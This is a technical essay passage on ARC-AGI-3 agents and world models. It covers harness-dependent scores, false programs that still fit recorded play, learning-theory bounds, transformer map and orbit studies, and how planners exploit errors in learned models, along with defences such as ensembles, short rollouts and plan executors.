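Rodionov has not been able to test his agents on the hidden games, so the scores on those games come from ARC Prize's tests of language models. These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers between turns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

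In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the same model gets very different results with the two harnesses on the semi-private games:

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
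| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

At max effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points, far more than the difference between any two agents in Rodionov's ablation. Higher effort also lowered the cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model.

The large gap has led to arguments over which score to quote. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers have no access to it. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them can use its harness. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a model can do in an agent like Rodionov's, whose conversation continues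 throughout a game.

An earlier OpenAI model shows the same effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of cd82, the painting game, once it could keep its reasoning and compact its conversation. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Harnesses may also explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5's scores of 51 to 75 in the ablation and its 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But the 0.43% also comes from harder, hidden games, so the effect of each factor can't be determined from these figures.

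Astra's success also suggests that a strong enough model can build a good world model for these games without being required to replay the record through an executable program. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the rules in logical form and inventing its own shorthand to track the state and plan. That sounds more like Rodionov's textual agent than his verification agent. As ARC Prize describes them, the two harnesses manage the model's memory and do not require this kind of replay. The model may well still check its rules against past observations in its own reasoning.

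A later model may have closed the remaining gap. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This is best treated as a press report until ARC Prize's own figures are at hand. Without knowing which harness was used, we also can't tell whether the gain is 0.1 points or 37.

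The three highest entries for the public games in a November 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are Tycho at 100.0%, Retrodict at 99.9% and Rodionov's agent at 99.0%. All three involve testing rules against recorded evidence. Retrodict, a language-model agent, must show that a proposed rule accounts for the recorded history before it takes any actions based on it. The teams report their own scores, which ARC Prize does not verify. These results suggest that agents can play very well with such checks, but the entries also use recent models, which would do well with simpler agents too.

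As of late November 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the four-way ablation. A replication will need weaker models or harder tasks, because a replay check can hardly improve the score of an agent that already reaches 99%. Rodionov proposes AGI Maze, a collection of partially observable tasks with held-out environments, on which he could repeat the comparisons.

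## Can a model reproduce every recorded observation and still be false?

It can, because a replay check covers only what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent in the corridor game presses RIGHT seven times and wins, and the bar drops from four lit cells to three at the third action and to two at the sixth. At least two programs reproduce this run exactly. In one, the bar loses a lit cell every three actions, which is the real rule. In the other, the bar loses a lit cell when the player first reaches cell 3 and again at cell 6.

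On a straight run, the number of actions always equals the player's cell number, so the two programs agree no matter how often the agent repeats the run. They disagree when the player turns back. After RIGHT, LEFT, RIGHT, the real rule gives three lit cells and the false one gives four.

Now suppose the next level has the same corridor and the same limit, but the player has to touch cell 7 and return to cell 0, which takes 14 actions. In the false program, the bar never drops below two cells, so the agent sees no sign of a limit and the plan succeeds. In the game, the attempt ends at the twelfth action with the player at cell 2. The agent would need to find a shortcut, but it has no reason to look for one because its program predicts that the plan will work.

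Seven actions test very little, even in a game this small. If pressing LEFT against the wall counts as an action, the player can be in 63 states before an attempt ends, with two keys to choose from in each. The straight run tests seven of these 126 transitions, so a program could be wrong about any of the other 119 and still pass.

The extreme case is the kind of lookup table that Rodionov forbids, which would store the eight pictures from the run and return the next one after each action. It would pass every check but predict nothing new. Recording more attempts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the table could store each picture under the full sequence of actions that led to it, and in a deterministic game no two entries would ever conflict.

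A model doesn't have to be built like the game to count as true here. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, no amount of play can distinguish two programs that give the same results for every possible sequence of actions. But a model must distinguish histories that could lead to different results later. The false corridor program does not, because it treats a player who has wandered between cells 0 and 2 for nine actions as no nearer the end than one who has just started.

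The same thing happens in real games such as tu93, where many hidden move budgets fit the first few pictures of the bar. Tycho doesn't keep all the programs that fit. The agent can write down rival explanations in its notes, but it plans with the one it chose to code.

### How much evidence would be enough?

Learning theory has a standard result on this, the Occam bound. Suppose someone tests programs on situations drawn independently and at random, and call a program bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of such situations wrong. A bad program passes one test with probability below 1 − ε, so it passes m tests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^L programs of L bits. The chance that any bad one among them passes every test is therefore at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

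m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many samples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every L-bit program that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε.

For a program of 2,000 bits, or only 250 characters of code, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, the bound requires (1,386.3 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 27,800 samples. In the two runs in which Tycho scored 100 on the public games, it took an average of 311 actions per game with GPT-5.6 Sol and 266 with Claude Opus 5. With 300 samples, the bound covers programs of up to about 17 bits, or two characters.

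The transitions an agent collects aren't independent samples either, because each state follows from the one before and the agent decides where to go. An agent that repeated the straight run 4,000 times would collect 28,000 transitions, more than the bound requires, and the false corridor program would fit them all. That would justify trusting the program only on straight runs.

Still, agents do finish these games, so their programs must often generalise much better than the bound guarantees. This form of the bound treats every string of 250 characters as equally plausible. Because of its training, a language model is much more likely to generate a rule that walls block the player, or that a shrinking bar is a timer, than a bizarre one. A version of the bound for this case replaces L with log₂(1/P), where P is the probability assigned to the program before seeing any evidence. A rule with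 a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, and about 200 samples are then enough.

The saving comes entirely from the agent's prior assumptions, so it depends on the game having the kind of simple rules the agent expects. If the game follows a rule the agent considered extremely unlikely, the correct program has a large L again, and a few hundred actions no longer guarantee that the agent will generalise correctly.

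Lehmann and colleagues measured how well such programs predict the next picture. In one version of Tycho, a failed check automatically triggered a repair. When this version had a working program, its prediction was accepted in 88.1% of graded steps. That is far better than the bound guarantees, but if errors were independent, only about 28% of ten-step predictions would be correct at every step. The programs also ran successfully before only 52% of actions, so the 88.1% figure may leave out the hardest moments.

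### Minimum description length

One way to make the preference for simple rules precise is minimum description length. For each candidate program H, add the bits needed to write the program to the bits needed to write the record D with the program's help:

total = L(H) + L(D | H).

The candidate with the smallest total is selected. If a program correctly predicts the whole record given the agent's actions, the second term is zero. A program that makes mistakes also needs a list of corrections, which adds to its total.

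This penalises lookup tables once the record is long enough. Each corridor picture takes 12 bits, so a table of 300 pictures takes 3,600 bits and keeps growing, while a 250-character program stays at 2,000 bits. But after seven actions the eight pictures take only 96 bits, so the table would probably have the smaller total, even with some code to read them. In ARC-AGI-3 a picture takes 16,384 bits before compression, so rules should take fewer bits than a table much sooner.

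Minimum description length is less helpful for choosing between rules. After the straight run, the shortest rule that fits may well be that the bar shows 4 − ⌊p/3⌋ lit cells, where p is the player's cell. This rule matches all eight pictures without counting actions or remembering the furthest cell reached. But it is false, because it predicts that a bar cell will relight whenever the player steps back from cell 3 to cell 2. An agent that always chose the simplest fitting program would drop the counter, which is the one variable it needs to understand the time limit.

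Description length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in term for the furthest cell reached, the false rule from the start of this section could be as short as the real one.

Rodionov says that minimum description length inspired his simplification prompts, but that they don't formally minimise anything. Among other things, the prompts instruct the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require. The action counter is one such distinction after a straight run in the corridor.

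### Directions without a map

Neural networks have a similar problem, and testing them on new data of the same kind may not reveal it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data included no map of it.

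The models did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal. A transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

But legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, without using any information about the board.

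In their own test, the researchers took two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Anyone with a map would accept the same onward routes after both. The researchers compared which onward routes the transformer accepted after each, using a score on which a correct map would get 1. The transformer trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk transformer's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

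This mattered when the transformers had to handle detours. The researchers replaced some of the turns a transformer chose with random legal ones and let it continue. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route transformer's routes were valid. Replacing 1% of turns cut this to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. With 75% of turns replaced, 74% of the random-walk transformer's routes were still valid.

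The random-walk transformer was larger and had more training data, but the variety of its routes probably mattered more than its size. Another transformer of the same size, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, fell to 52% when 1% of turns were replaced. As in the corridor, a record of direct journeys contains little evidence about what happens off the direct path.

The exact scores depend on the researchers' decision to count a continuation as accepted if the transformer gave each step a probability above 1%. The detour results don't depend on this threshold, because a route is either valid or invalid. A follow-up, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), avoids the threshold by testing models with adversarial sequences.

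### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict motion accurately without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets, using 10 million sequences, each from a different simulated solar system. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

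The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, which makes the force on a planet proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further to output forces, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its outputs. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

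Part of this test may have been unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The orbits therefore contained little information about the planet's mass, which the network needed and the comparison model was given directly. That might explain some of the strange formulas, but not why distance is missing from several of them, since distance can be calculated from the positions.

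Vafa and colleagues also ran a simpler test that avoids this difficulty and closely resembles the corridor game. A player moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Five kinds of network learned to predict the moves, and their top prediction was always legal. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks on a small number of labelled histories, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to histories that ended at the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and the best network 0.78.

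The networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same legal moves. For example, all three middle positions allow every move, so confusing them doesn't harm the next prediction. But one is a single step from the left wall and another is a single step from the right, so the difference can soon affect which moves are legal.

These tests draw on the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds, roughly, that no learning method beats another when averaged over every rule that could have produced the data. A method that learns well from little evidence must therefore favour some rules over others, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which rules their networks favoured.

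*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly learned this in training, which made distances hard to compute. They trained new transformers on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors.

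These transformers learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, a transformer encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two, a transformer encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second a Newtonian one.

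The arithmetic of motion suggests why two positions had this effect. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t and Δt is a short time step, the next position is roughly

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (Δt)²a,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only rₜ and rₜ₋₁ can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute something close to a. The designers' restriction, and not any extra evidence about gravity, led it to represent the force.

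The Keplerian model made more accurate forecasts, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have favoured it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their method shows only that the network contains information about force, and a researcher has to know what to look for, so it would be of limited use for finding an unknown law.

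### Testing a model in an altered world

If a record can't distinguish a true model from a false one, a test can put the learner in a situation the record doesn't cover. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for this called WorldTest. A person or an AI system first explores an environment without rewards, restarting it as often as they like. They know what type of test will follow but not its details. When they choose to, they move on to a modified version of the environment with a defined task.

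Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Each world has three tests, making 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the learner watches a run with parts of the pictures hidden, then chooses the missing part of the last picture from six options.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes during play. The learner has to report the first step at which this shows, with partial credit for a late answer and none for a premature one.
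- In planning, the learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, with no restarts.

Any of these tests could distinguish the two corridor programs described at the start of this section. A masked-frame test, for example, might hide the bar while the player walks to cell 2 and back. Someone who believed the false rule would then say that four cells are lit, when the correct answer is three.

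Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People scored higher on all three kinds of test. Spending more on computation didn't reliably close the gap, since scores across the models rose steadily with cost per problem in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

The comparison favors people, though. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, chosen to represent someone making a real effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, humans get full marks if five of the twenty succeed. Each AI model had one attempt. The models are also old, and little can be inferred from their results about newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

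How people and models explored may be more informative than their scores. Restarts and deliberate waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people were also much more likely to repeat a similar series of actions. Repeating a run with one thing changed is a good way to find out what that thing does, and Warrier and colleagues think people were testing hypotheses this way. They acknowledge they haven't shown that restarting caused the better scores.

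The models also had trouble discarding a rule once they had learned it. In masked-frame prediction, some identified observations that contradicted the rule but still used it to choose their answer. Better exploration would not have helped in those cases, because the models already had the evidence against the rule.

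## What happens when an agent plans inside a false model?

An agent that plans inside a false model can still succeed. The corridor program that ties the bar to cells 3 and 6 is false, but an agent planning with it still finds the seven-action win on the first level. A false model can hurt an agent in two main ways. Small errors can accumulate over a long plan until the predicted outcome bears little resemblance to the real one. The search for a good plan can also select exactly the plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. These two failures are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may not prevent the other.

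### Errors add up along a plan

If a model gets 99% of steps right, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a 50-step prediction is entirely correct about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 100-step prediction about 37%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the 100-step figure to about 90%.

Real models don't behave quite like this. Some errors disappear as the plan continues. If a corridor model puts the player at cell 2 when the player is really at cell 1, pressing LEFT twice puts the player at cell 0 in both the model and reality. A miscount of the actions taken, however, never goes away. Errors in a program also occur in particular situations rather than at random. A program with the wrong rule for walls is wrong at every wall and probably fine elsewhere, so its accuracy over a long plan depends mostly on whether the player runs into a wall.

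### Search picks out errors

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, which is typically about 2.5, and then gets 0. With 10 plans the highest prediction is typically about 1.5, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9. More searching makes the agent overestimate its plan more without making the plan better. This can happen even if every plan is one step long, so it doesn't depend on errors adding up over many steps.

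Searching still helps if the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring plan has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The agent is too optimistic, but it does much better than it would by picking at random.

The problem gets worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose again that all 100 plans are worth 0. For the 90 that stick to familiar situations, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the 10 that lead somewhere unfamiliar, the standard deviation is 2. The plan with the highest predicted value will be one of those 10 more than 99% of the time, so the search steers the agent towards the situations that the model predicts worst. Researchers call this model exploitation: finding plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

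A planner can exploit a program in the same way. Suppose the corridor player has only pressed RIGHT, and the agent's program handles LEFT by subtracting 1 from the player's position, with no rule for the wall. The program stores the corridor as a list whose last item is the goal. In Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so the program predicts that pressing LEFT at cell 0 wins the level immediately. Even if the rest of the program is correct, a search for the shortest route tries one-move plans first, so it finds this plan before the real solution. Rodionov's planner check would also accept the plan, because it only runs plans inside the model.

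### Ha and Schmidhuber's fireballs

In the best-known case of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent was trained to play a scenario in VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, which the player has to dodge. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 attempts counts as solving the task.

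The researchers recorded 10,000 attempts by a player moving at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers and reconstruct it. Another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The researchers then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary method to find the variants that survived longest.

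In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some attempts, kept the model's monsters from ever shooting a fireball. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were unusually easy for the controller to find because it could read the model's internal memory, roughly as if a player could see inside the game engine.

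Their remedy was to make the model more random. The prediction network gives a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the sampled frames vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
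|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the end in the model but did slightly worse than a random player in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, it hardly needed to exploit the model, because the model's monsters never fired whatever the controller did. Nearly every controller gets a perfect score in such a model, so a controller can't learn anything by training in it. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation.

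At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the model, because the added randomness had made the model harder than the game. At 1.30 the model was too hard, and the real score fell again. The score inside the model keeps falling as the temperature rises, so the researchers had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting.

A small unofficial reproduction by cybertronai also found that a controller trained without added noise failed to carry its skill over to the game.

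### Exploitation in recent systems

Planners still exploit errors in much newer world models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. In some failed attempts, the gripper closed and missed the cube, but the world model had predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. The paper concludes that better search can't fix such an error, since it would only find the imaginary grasps more reliably. The two world models it used, LeWorldModel and PLDM, predict latent states instead of reconstructing frames, so planners can also exploit models that aren't trained by reconstruction.

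Video models add a further difficulty, because a convincing prediction can still lead to a poor action. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate a video of what a robot arm would do after each possible action, then chose the action whose video showed the arm's tip getting closest to a target. In one example, a sharp video showed the tip reaching the target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. Another model's video of the same scene was blurred and showed a ghostly second arm, but it led to the best available action.

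Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of using more computation to make such a choice. Generating more videos for each action averages out random variation but not systematic error. Considering more actions can turn up a better one, but it also raises the chance of choosing an action whose value the model overestimates, especially one that is rare in the training data.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that the problem is close to unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) one way while the real environment ranks them the other way. The corridor program with the missing wall is exploitable because it ranks pressing LEFT above walking right, while the real environment ranks walking right higher.

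The paper's main theorem covers agents that can adjust the probability of each action by arbitrarily small amounts. For these agents, every false model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. If a small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. If no policy has such a change, the paper shows that the two rankings must be identical. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

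The theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists. The difference in value could be tiny, and a planner might never encounter the pair. The theorem also doesn't show that exploitation is inevitable when an agent chooses from a short list of fixed plans, although the paper found no simple condition that rules it out in that case.

### Penalties for uncertainty

One defence is to train several models on the same record, starting each from different random parameters. Such a group is called an ensemble. The models tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to differ where there is little, so a planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement:

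score = average prediction − λ × standard deviation of the predictions,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models predict values of 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5 for a familiar plan, and 12, 2, 11, 3 and 12 for an unfamiliar one. The averages are 6 and 8, so without a penalty the unfamiliar plan wins. With λ = 1, the scores are about 5.4 and 3.5, and the familiar plan wins. A method called MOReL goes further and treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends from which the agent never returns.

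Five models take about five times as much computation as one. A bigger drawback is that the agent also rejects unfamiliar plans that would have worked. This may be acceptable for a robot that could break something, but in a new ARC-AGI-3 game almost everything is unfamiliar, and an agent that avoids uncertainty might never find the goal. Some older exploration methods, such as R-Max, instead send the agent towards the parts of the environment it is unsure about. Which approach is better depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

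The penalty also fails if all the models make the same mistake. If all five had predicted 12 for the unfamiliar plan, there would have been no penalty. Similarly, a language model might write five versions of the corridor program and leave out the wall in every one. Kim and colleagues object to such penalties because generative models can be confident even about situations far from their training data.

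They propose measuring coverage from the data instead. If a planner always chooses an action that the training data contains in half of the clips, that action gets a weight of 2. If the data contains it in only 5% of clips, the weight is 20. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with each alternative of always taking one fixed action, and computes roughly

predicted gain − model error × difference in weights.

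Suppose the model predicts a gain of 0.3 and its error is 0.1. If the difference in weights is 2, the predicted gain minus the error times that difference is 0.1, which supports the planner's choice. If the difference is 5, the result is −0.2, and the data can't support the choice.

In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, average regret (the value lost by not taking the best action) was 0.06 for decisions that passed this test and 0.38 for those that failed. The full method, which can also retrain the model and collect new data, reduced regret by 10% to 25% compared with the best rule that used a pessimistic estimate of each action's value. But the planner in these experiments made one choice per scene and then observed the whole video, so the results don't show how well the test would work for a long plan with many choices.

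### Short rollouts

A rollout is a sequence of steps that an agent generates with its model. Errors have less time to add up in short rollouts. DreamerV3 stops after 15 steps and uses its critic to estimate later rewards, and the unofficial VizDoom reproduction stops after 40. The reproduction's recorded attempts averaged only about 22 steps, and in rollouts of 100 steps or more its model became too unreliable to train the controller.

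*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives how far ahead an agent can safely look. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the most probability that it misplaces for any state and action. An agent that discounts each later reward by a factor of γ has an "effective horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

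Within this horizon, if one policy does better than another by more than ε in the model, it never does worse by more than ε in reality. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Raising H to 101 requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

The guarantee is very conservative. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so the guarantee would require δ to be about 0.000009. Its model of Minecraft almost certainly isn't that accurate everywhere, but the agent still finds diamonds. The guarantee is almost useless when the model is a deterministic program, because if the program gets even one transition wrong, however obscure, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε.

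Short rollouts prevent the agent from seeing distant rewards. In the corridor, no five-step plan from cell 0 reaches the goal, so all such plans look equally good unless something else, such as a critic, estimates what comes later. That estimate can be wrong too. Short rollouts also don't stop a planner from exploiting model errors that predict reward within a few steps, such as the imaginary win in the corridor, which takes a single press of LEFT.

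Some researchers restrict the search instead. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares exploited models to image classifiers that can be made to mislabel a picture by slightly altering it. It uses the world model mainly to judge proposed plans, with only short corrections to them, rather than letting an optimizer search freely for the actions the model rates highest. It reports that this improved control without any change to the model. The agent then depends on the proposals, though, because it can't choose a good plan that was never proposed.

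### Training on the states that planning visits

A planner that exploits a model's errors also reveals where they are. If the agent carries out the plan and records what happens, the recording becomes training data for the situation the model predicted wrongly. Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round of training for their own task, but for harder tasks they suggested repeating a cycle in which the agent acts in the real game, retrains the world model on what it recorded, and improves the controller inside the model.

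*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* tried it on the imaginary grasps. The researchers ran the trained planner, collected its attempts, trained the world model further on them and then retrained the planner. These are the success rates, in percent, for easier and harder versions of the cube task:

| World model | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
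| LeWorldModel | 92.7 | 95.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3 | 93.3 | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The weaker model gained the most, improving by 18 points on the hard task. The researchers ran two rounds and kept whichever did better in validation, which was the first for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM. Grasps that missed but succeeded in the model's predictions became much rarer with LeWorldModel. Exploitation could return because the retrained planner searches a model with new errors, but the paper leaves open when this would happen.

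The method gets its data from real failures. These do little harm in a simulator, but a physical robot might damage something, and an agent in ARC-AGI-3 loses points for every action. CURE tries to limit the number of trials by calculating how many clips of each action are missing. With 1,000 clips, ten possible actions and a maximum weight of 5, each action should make up at least 1/(10 × 5), or 2%, of the data, which is 20 clips. An action with 5 clips is therefore 15 short, and one with none is 20 short. CURE collects more clips of the actions with the largest shortfalls.

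### Checking predictions while the plan runs

The coding agents for ARC-AGI-3 mostly rely on another defence: comparing the model's predictions with the game while carrying out a plan. Rodionov's first agent does this with a program called the plan executor. The agent gives it a list of actions, and the executor runs them in both the world model and the game. After each action that doesn't end the attempt, it compares the predicted picture with the real one. If they differ, it stops and saves the evidence for the agent to inspect. It also stops when the level ends.

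An agent can score much higher if it stops as soon as its plan goes wrong. Suppose a level has a human baseline of 50 actions, and the agent's 50-action plan goes wrong at the second action. If the agent stops there and then finds a correct plan of 50 more actions, it uses 52 actions and scores 100 × (50/52)², or about 92. If it first carries out the other 48 useless actions, it uses 100 and scores 25.

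However, the executor can only react to visible errors. Suppose the agent plans the corridor level from the previous section, where the player has to touch cell 7 and return to cell 0, using the program that wrongly ties the bar to cells 3 and 6. The predicted pictures match the real ones until the player reaches cell 7. On the ninth action, as the player heads back, a bar cell goes out that the program predicted would stay lit, and the executor stops. The player is at cell 5 with three actions left, too few to return to cell 0. The agent has at least learned that the bar is still shrinking, and can look for a shorter route next time. If the first wrong prediction is that a deadly obstacle is harmless, as in DreamTeam's game of tu93, the executor stops too late for the agent to do even that.

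It is unclear how much the executor helped in practice, because no experiment has isolated its effect.

In principle, though, executing a plan can expose false models that replay can't. A replay check removes only the models that the record contradicts. The remaining models all agree with the record, so only new actions can show which of them are false. When an executor carries out a plan, each action also tests the model. But the plan tests the model only in the situations it reaches, so the agent has to explore to test the rest.

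### Schema

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues (2026), combines all of this. As Lehmann and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a permanent record of every transition and writes its hypotheses as Python programs. Schema tests each program against the full history, a step called backtesting, and searches for plans only with programs that pass, whereas in Rodionov's set-up an agent can keep planning with a model that fails. Schema queues the chosen actions and cancels the remaining ones if a prediction is wrong.

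The agent can also make probes, which are actions chosen because rival hypotheses predict different results. Suppose the corridor player has pressed RIGHT twice and is unsure whether the bar counts actions or responds to cell 3. Pressing LEFT would test this, because it would darken a bar cell only if the bar counts actions. Pressing RIGHT again would darken one under both hypotheses. OPINE-World likewise directs exploration towards effects that its model can't explain.

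That probe takes two actions, one to step back and one to return. If the human baseline is seven, a win in nine actions scores about 60 instead of 100. On the first of five levels, which carries 1/15 of the weight, this lowers the game score by about 2.6 points. Failing the last level because of an unnoticed time limit would lose 33 points. Probing early in a game is therefore worthwhile if the rule matters later, but the agent usually can't tell in advance whether it will.

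Schema's announcement, as quoted by the Hacker News user westurner, claims 99% (98.98% before rounding) on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, two of Anthropic's models, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are self-reported and don't directly measure performance on the hidden games. Both scores combine results from more than one run. Lehmann and colleagues explain that Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed those with scores below 80, and the better of the two runs counted. The GPT-5.6 Sol score follows the same rule, with reruns at a higher effort setting.

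Keeping the better of two runs raises a score for the same reason that the best of 100 worthless plans looks good. If an agent averages 60 on a game with a standard deviation of 20, the better of two independent runs averages about 71. The rule applied only to the weaker games, and Fable 5 may be better at some of them, so how much the rule raised the score is unknown. But the score isn't comparable with one from a single run of a fixed agent.

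It also doesn't show that backtesting, probes or cancelled queues were responsible. Lehmann and colleagues also describe PRO-LONG, a much simpler system that gives a coding agent a searchable log of everything that has happened and doesn't require a world model. With Fable 5 and one run per game, it scored 94.6. Its agents sometimes wrote their own simulators and search programs anyway.

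## Does reconstruction make a model fit incidental detail?

In neural models it often does. In models written as code, researchers have worried about it far more than they have measured it.

The worry covers two faults. One is wasted capacity, where the model learns something true about its observations that is irrelevant to the task. The other is overfitting, where the model contains special cases that fit only the record. Suppose the corridor game had a decorative star that blinked at every fifth action. A program with that rule would use a line of code on an irrelevant detail, but its predictions would stay correct. A program that only darkened the star at step 5 would fit a nine-action record and be wrong at step 10. Research on neural models has mostly studied wasted capacity, whereas concerns about code involve both faults.

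### What a pixel loss pays for

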